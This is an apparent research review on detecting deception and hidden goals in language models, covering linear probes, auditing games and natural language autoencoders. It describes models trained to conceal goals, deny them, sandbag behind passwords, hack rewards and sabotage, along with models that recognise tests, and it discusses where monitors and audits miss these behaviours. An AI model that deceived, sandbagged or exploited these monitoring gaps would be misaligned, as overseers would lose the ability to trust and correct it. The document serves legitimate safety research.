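Researchers can train a probe without a theory of how a model deceives. They record the model's activations on answers they consider deceptive and on answers they consider honest, then train the probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart. If the deceptive answers differ internally from the honest ones in some consistent way, the probe can use that difference even if nobody can say what it is. It can also combine many weak signals, so it can work even if no single feature represents deception.

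### From activations to an alarm

Most deception probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation at some layer by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until s is high on most deceptive examples and low on most honest ones. An answer has many tokens, so researchers often average s over all of them. The probe flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

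A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. Researchers often set the threshold so that the probe flags a fixed share of honest answers, typically 1%, and report the share of lies it catches. They also report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for random scoring.

If lies are rare, a probe that flags only 1% of honest answers can still produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 1 in 10,000 of which is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of lies. It flags 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, or about 105 false alarms for each lie caught. An alarm therefore raises the probability that an answer is deceptive from 0.01% to just under 1%. That may be enough to decide which answers to examine more closely, but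 not to conclude that a particular answer was a lie. To have one false alarm per lie caught, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%. This can happen because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a monitor has to use one that almost no honest answer exceeds. The agents were Gemini models, and the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts, so it was not detecting a state inside Gemini.

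### The 2025 probe in later tests

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), describes how the probe is trained. The researchers prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then write the start of its answer themselves, for example "The blue whale is the". They leave the sentence unfinished so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. The answer is the same under both prompts, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations.

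The probe worked surprisingly well in very different situations. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

The error rates were less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the published code did not set the threshold the way its accompanying paper described. When they followed the description, the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

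Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. In one example from the worst dataset, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to say whether the company had known about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

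Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers, but the original probe had learned the wrong difference for most of these datasets. Some of the new probes may also have learned quirks of their own dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small Llama model. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.606 at detecting deliberate underperformance, while one trained on deliberate underperformance scored 0.869.

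*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined what the 2025 probe had learned by having models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.862 when the honest answers came from the ordinary assistant, but in that test the false answers could be identified from the prompt alone. When the honest and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe scored 0.438, which is worse than guessing.

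In another test, the model had to put its answers to questions such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", obeyed it. The probe scored 0.170, so it was largely tracking whether the model followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe partly on examples where obeying the prompt required a false answer, and it scored 0.976 on the characters with the shared prompt. Better data can evidently remove a confusion that researchers have already identified. But on Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confusions and still scored 0.171 on the characters.

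Many probes also learn from lies that a model told on request. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models, based on requested and spontaneous lies combined. On spontaneous lies alone, the scores were between 0.53 and 0.72.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap for lies that models were trained to tell. They fine-tuned models to have a hidden belief or behaviour, reason about it in writing, and deny it when asked. The 2025 probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained ones. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the drop in accuracy is partly due to using a threshold set on ordinary answers, which doesn't transfer to the trained lies.

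### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Some lies are word for word the same as an honest answer. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B has an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases.

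Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure knowledge directly. They compared a model's activations on questions it could answer with its activations on questions nobody could answer, adding the same denial after each question. The resulting activation direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. Across the benchmark, none of the six detectors they evaluated at a 1% false alarm rate caught as many as half the lies on any model.

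*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with more data and larger probes. The team trained on up to 152,980 transcripts, and their most powerful probe is a small transformer that combines many layers and tokens. Their best probe detected agents secretly pursuing a side task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

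They also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied having a goal it had and truthfully denied having goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.63 on the worst. This is good evidence that the earlier failures were partly due to weak probes. However, a much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

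### What a label of deception assumes

All these scores compare a probe's alarms with labels that someone assigned. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the labels themselves are in doubt, because a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve before labeling an answer as strategic deception.

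A model trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt might be deceiving people, or it might only be reacting to the phrase. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously not fooled, the second explanation looks more likely. Similarly, researchers can change what the model's listener knows, or what the model stands to gain, and see whether its behaviour changes. If only the phrase affects its behaviour, the model is probably just reacting to it.

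If a model's falsehood is only a trained response to a trigger, a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag it, and the test would wrongly count this as a miss. A detector that did flag it might be useless against a strategic deceiver. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe to catch models with such triggers. It scored 0.549 when von Klinski and colleagues tried it on their role-played falsehoods.

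Role-play is hard to label too. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and falsely assured the president that some documents were safe. It also described its own posture and facial expression, which suggests it was writing fiction and not trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count false statements made in character as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. If lying required an intention to mislead, a probe that did not flag many of these statements would be correct.

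In another test, Gemma 3 had to give a single-letter answer to a question about viruses after the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon. It often gave a wrong letter, then told the user it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. The test's rule labels the wrong letter as deceptive, even though the model admitted what it was doing.

Some labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for a set of lies of this kind, and the model disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples marked as lies. If the model was right, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

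Researchers can look for better evidence of a model's beliefs, for example in its written reasoning or in how it behaves when it has no reason to lie. But showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so, as Cooney and colleagues point out, the tests are restricted to lies that some method can already detect in at least some setting. They leave out the lies that no method has detected, which may matter most to an auditor.

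Hollinsworth and colleagues label "knowing falsehoods" instead of deception, so they don't have to establish that the model aims to deceive. They still have to assume that the model believes what it has read, because in most of their training examples it contradicts something stated earlier in the transcript. Their labels also leave out statements that are true but misleading.

### Labelling cheating from the outside

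Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because the evidence is often in the transcript. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way its developers did not want, for example by copying an answer key or tampering with the tests that grade its code. *HACKTRACE* (2026) labels 173,561 coding runs by whether the model attempted a shortcut, successful or not, which does not require judging what the model believed. Such labels still contain mistakes, and the evaluation organisation METR (2025) expected an error rate of about 6% in one part of its collection of agent transcripts.

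In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published probes for reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* reports this behaviour in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks. The researchers found a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, using simple synthetic code examples. They then checked which internet texts activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and not in ordinary use. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when monitoring the written reasoning.

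At these rates, false alarms are hardly a problem. If half of 10,000 runs involve reward hacking, the probe from the earlier example, which catches 95% of cases and has a 1% false alarm rate, flags 4,750 reward-hacking runs and 50 honest ones. About 99% of its alarms are correct, compared with about 1% when the behaviour is rare.

A probe is easiest to validate on behavior that people can already detect without it. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small model that learned to exploit a planted bug in the program grading its arithmetic. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output. Probes may still be worthwhile because they take little compute, or because some shortcuts are hard to see in the text. But researchers have to find those hidden shortcuts by other means before they can measure how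 many the probe misses.

Goodfire's title also goes further than labels of behaviour can support. A direction that responds to cheating and to texts about gaming a test is evidence that the model represents something like cheating. To show that the model "knows" it is cheating in a sense that affects what it does, researchers would also have to show that the model uses this representation.

### What an alarm supports, and what its absence supports

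A probe is better suited to supporting the claim that an event happened than to supporting the other four forms of safety claim. An alarm from the probe is evidence of an event of the kind it was trained on. The strength of that evidence depends on the probe's error rates in similar cases and on how common such events are.

A probe's alarm is weaker evidence that the model has an intention to deceive. It shows only that the activations carry the information, which is the first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three conditions for a representation.

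A probe alone does not show what causes a model's behaviour. Yoo and Skapars state that they did not remove their directions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested both detection and control, and found that success at one did not always come with success at the other. A developer who removes the direction that a probe uses may therefore disable the probe without stopping the deception.

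A claim that deception is absent depends on how many lies the probe misses. In the example with a million answers, the chance that an answer is deceptive falls from 1 in 10,000 before the test to about 1 in 200,000 if the probe does not flag it. If the probe catches only 18.9% of lies, as in *AgentDecept*, the chance falls only to about 1 in 12,000. If the probe flags lies no more often than honest answers, the lack of a flag is not evidence that an answer is honest.

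Hollinsworth and colleagues produced an example of this last case by training a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, while treating free users normally. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user could therefore get a denial that the probe doesn't flag, even though the model still misleads enterprise customers.

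Claims about untested conditions are harder still to support, because a probe needs activations, which don't exist until somebody runs the prompt. Smith and colleagues note that a detector will generalise only if some consistent mechanism operates whenever the model deceives. If deception is sometimes tacit, like the chess program's preference for sacrifices, there may be no such mechanism. People can use a probe on the kinds of lies it was tested on without an account of the mechanism, but relying on it for other kinds requires assuming that they involve the same internal state, which is a claim about the mechanism.

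## Which tools have found planted goals, and at what level of description?

An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, but doesn't know what the goal is, has no examples to train a probe on and has to search more widely. Researchers test such searches with auditing games, in which they train a goal or habit into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score the auditors and compare their tools.

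### A goal planted with invented research

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. Developers often train chat models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Reward models make mistakes, so a chat model could learn to aim for high scores at the expense of good answers. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku this goal on purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages:

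1. The model trained on text that included invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, of errors that all reward models share. The study listed 52 supposed preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

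One can describe the result finely, as 47 odd habits, or coarsely, as a model that does whatever it thinks reward models rate highly. The auditors had to find the coarse description, which shows what the seemingly unrelated habits have in common. Unlike the list of habits, it also predicts what the model might do if it learned of another error in reward models.

Three of the four teams of human auditors found the planted goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But people can audit the same model this way only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to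 fixate on an early hypothesis, and when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high, since Bricken and colleagues had also used this model while developing the agents.

Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to finding the planted goals. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the model questions.

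One objection is that the feature list mainly helped the agents search incriminating training data. A feature's label comes from the passages that activate it most, so if those passages include the invented Oxford documents, looking up the feature amounts to looking up the documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents.

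This result fits the objection, but it may have another explanation. The second autoencoder may have lacked a feature for reward-model errors even though the model used the concept, as autoencoders often lack features for rare concepts. Either way, the feature list revealed the goal only when its makers had the text that planted it. An auditor looking for an unknown goal can't be sure of having the right text.

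Searching the training text directly can work even better. In later runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly searched there.

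### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool may find one planted goal only because that goal was easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

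The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing and, for some models, also penalising answers that revealed the behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could talk to the model it was auditing and had at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The table gives some of the success rates across all the audited models.

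| Extra tool | What the auditor gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | Text the model writes outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Answers that continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Answers after a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

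The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same three methods did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The internal tools, which included a sparse autoencoder, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had not been penalized for confessing. On models trained with that penalty, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering did the most harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent time investigating.

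The sparse autoencoder helped most with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Without extra tools, the agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. When the autoencoder showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, it succeeded in 14.

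Features were less useful for investigating a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder produced a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about coding and puzzles. The feature indicated only the subject, and the agent still had to find out what the model does when that subject comes up. Sheshadri and colleagues call such failures a "tool-to-agent gap" and expect that more capable agents may narrow it.

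Another model gives exclusively positive feedback, but only to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped to find this. The autoencoder and the activation oracle read activations from 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered the relevant state. When the helper had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

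### Models that hid what they could do

Every model in *AuditBench* has something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often auditors would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. One team, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging:

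- Cedar, based on Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a model about a ninth of its size on many kinds of test, unless the prompt began with a password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a matter of layout: two spaces of indentation in the description of its tools, where four are usual.
- Baobab and Maple were harmless but had distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in mid-argument.
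- Yew was a small, harmless model with added layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger than it was.

In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts that might improve performance, and running deception probes like those Apollo Research had published. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They thought each harmless model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

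The probes had flagged Cedar, with high scores across many of its tests, and the researchers later found that these scores fell when Cedar received its password. But similar probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and those for Oak didn't work at all. The auditors had no good way to tell which signals to trust, so they mostly set the probes aside.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test, and the auditors became 96% sure that it was sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where it would have raised the score by 35 percentage points. They finished with two correct verdicts out of five. The method also produces false alarms. It raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab was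 not sandbagging.

The most successful method didn't describe the inside of the model. A little training can test whether a model's behaviour can improve on what it has shown, without revealing how the model held back. The training may also remove the sandbagging before anybody has established that it was there. Taylor and colleagues consider removal more practical than detection for now, though they warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist the training.

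After the game, the researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder. A feature labelled as the assistant admitting it may be wrong was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chat. But the most active feature during tests in the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging, looked equally suspicious. It was about refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. The researchers could not agree on how much the feature list would have helped them in the game.

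### From an activation to a sentence and back

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor a list of subjects, but the answer to an auditing game is a sentence about what the model does. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a tool that produces sentences directly, called a natural language autoencoder. It works as follows:

1. The model under study processes some text, and the researcher records its activations at one layer for one token. Call this list of numbers *h*.
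2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces a list of numbers, *ĥ*, as its best guess at *h*.
4. Training reduces the squared distance |*h* − *ĥ*|². The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better guess.

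The quality of the reconstruction is the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The reconstructors for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so translating the activations into English lost 20% to 40% of the variance.

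The score does not require a description to be readable or true. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This initial training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting far from the style of the summaries.

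Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the Oxford goal. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented documents, though the verbaliser still began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained traces of what that model had learned. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the earlier game. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions that identified this as a case of known reward-model biases, some of which named the Oxford study.

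Agents with only this tool and conversation could sometimes find the goal without access to any training data. The technology site Noqta (2026) gives their success rate as 12–15%, compared with under 3% for the baselines. This answers the objection about searching documents, since the agents had none to search, but they still usually missed the goal.

The two autoencoders also found different things. The sparse autoencoder had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models. The natural language autoencoder helped agents find the common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. In a version of the natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so an auditor who read only that layer would have found habits but might have missed the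 goal.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, the test provides little evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. However, the verbaliser's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

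To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and these errors were independent, this rule would flag about 5% of responses, so the results need to be compared with ordinary use. The rule flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

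Nobody can directly check whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. Measured awareness rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within the noise. The researchers treat the measure as a way to compare tests, and don't claim that a figure of 20% means the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time.

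The descriptions also contain many invented details. Given a text about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once. Invented details were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

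Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, presents the work on Opus 4.6 less cautiously, under the heading "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

### Does the description explain anything?

Checking an explanation against the text catches invented names but not false claims about what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training doesn't catch such claims either, because the score depends on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation from the explanation, not on whether the explanation is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second says what it does. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor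 to recover the activation, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with a falsehood, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstructed activation.

They contrast this with the Dallas experiment, in which researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model and checked its answer. That test could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

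Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a finding about natural language autoencoders that seems to count against this argument. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing. And if false claims did lower the score, training should have made them rarer.

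Another possible reply is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words picked out a state that affects the output. But the intervention showed this, not the reconstruction score, which would have been as high for any wording that led to the same activation.

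By this argument, the checks on Opus 4.6 show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. A state that responds to artificial prompts, or to the format of benchmark questions, could also have passed all of the checks.

Šekrst and Geld add that confirming descriptions by other means is easiest where it matters least. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English. For a hidden goal in a released model, there may be no such training data to find.

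Šekrst and Geld seem right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. But hidden goals are easier to confirm than Šekrst and Geld suggest, because an intervention doesn't require anybody to know the goal in advance. In the intervention they propose, an auditor edits the part of the description about what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that part. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

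To study test awareness, the auditor could also use real requests that look like benchmark questions, such as a student's homework. A state that tracks the format should be active on these requests, while a belief about being tested should depend on other signs that the user is real. This would rule out the simpler explanation that the state only tracks the format, but it wouldn't settle what the model believes.

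### Planted goals, unplanned goals and failed searches

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas an unplanned goal could develop gradually and affect many parts. Unlike an unplanned goal, the Oxford goal also came with documents that named it, and the most useful descriptions in the later audit repeated that name.

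Some planted behaviours may be harder to find than real ones. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model by direct training, so it never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that sandbags as part of a plan might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, or have a clearer internal representation of deceiving people. But it might also notice an audit and adapt, which Cedar could not do.

The Russian answers show that a tool can help explain a fault that nobody planted. However, the researchers had already seen the strange answers and were looking for a cause. An auditor searching for a hidden goal may have no strange behaviour to start from.

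A failed search, like a probe that raises no alarm, is stronger evidence that nothing is there if the method usually finds what it is looking for. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit finds 58% of such goals, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. At 22%, the average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the chance falls only to about 8%.

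Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because success depends heavily on the behaviour. Without extra tools, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. If every run had an independent 22% chance of success, 16 runs would find the goal 98% of the time, but a tool that can't bring out a certain kind of goal will mostly fail again when it is rerun.

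An auditor can at least measure how often audits find the kind of goal in question. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either harmless model. The researchers conclude that their audit would detect overt attempts by current Claude models to sabotage the company. The detection rate could be much lower for a saboteur trained to conceal itself. The auditors of Cedar had 160 hours and recommended it for release.

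## How small must an explanation be for a person to check it, and what is lost in shrinking it?

An explanation can be short enough for anyone to read and still take an enormous amount of work to check, so it helps to distinguish the size of the model, the size of the explanation, and the work needed to show that the explanation is true of the model.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small models that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each model has 8,320 weights, and its explanation takes one sentence: the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. But establishing a model's accuracy by trial requires running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

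Gross and colleagues suggest that understanding a model should make this check less work. If it doesn't, the explanation may have left out something that the model's accuracy depends on.

### Proofs that use an explanation

They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no neurons. A typical model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies what it attends to into the output, and the order of the four numbers hardly matters.

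The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each one computes a minimum accuracy from a model's weights and includes a general argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the strategy uses the worst possible case.

One strategy certifies an input by checking only simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. This reduces the work from roughly 64⁴ cases to 64³. Shorter proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. The shortest also replace the attention pattern with its dominant part and bound the rest. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

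| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Simplify attention as well | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

With a guarantee of 70.2%, the model may also be right on the other 29.8% of inputs, but the proof doesn't show that it is. Many of these inputs are near ties. When a 50 appears with three 49s, it gets only about 53% of the attention, so the result depends on exactly what the model copies from the 49s. With three 45s, it gets more than 99%. The shorter proofs save work by counting inputs as errors when the runner-up is too close.

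The last column shows how much of the model each proof treats as unexplained. Gross and colleagues define unexplained dimensionality as the number of free values still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. For example, a table that assigns two arbitrary numbers to each of 64 inputs has 128 unexplained dimensions. The brute-force proof treats the model as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵, or 2³⁰, unexplained dimensions. This is far more than the model's 8,320 weights, because the proof doesn't use the fact that those weights produce the whole table. The next proof treats the model as a few tables, the largest of which are 64 by 64.

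In general, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were shorter but gave weaker guarantees. The loss comes from compression rather than from understanding the model better. Among proofs that simplified attention in the same way, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention was close to the simple pattern. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation doesn't quite fit the model.

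The computation saved grows quickly with the size of the task. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, running a model on every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The proof that checks simpler inputs took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

For many safety claims, 88.4% or even 95.3% would be far too low. In the four-number task, a 95.3% guarantee leaves the model's behavior unproven on about 790,000 inputs. But the proofs deal with inputs in groups, so a reviewer can see which groups are covered and recalculate the guarantee for a different mix of inputs, which isn't possible with only an average score on a sample.

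### How small errors add up

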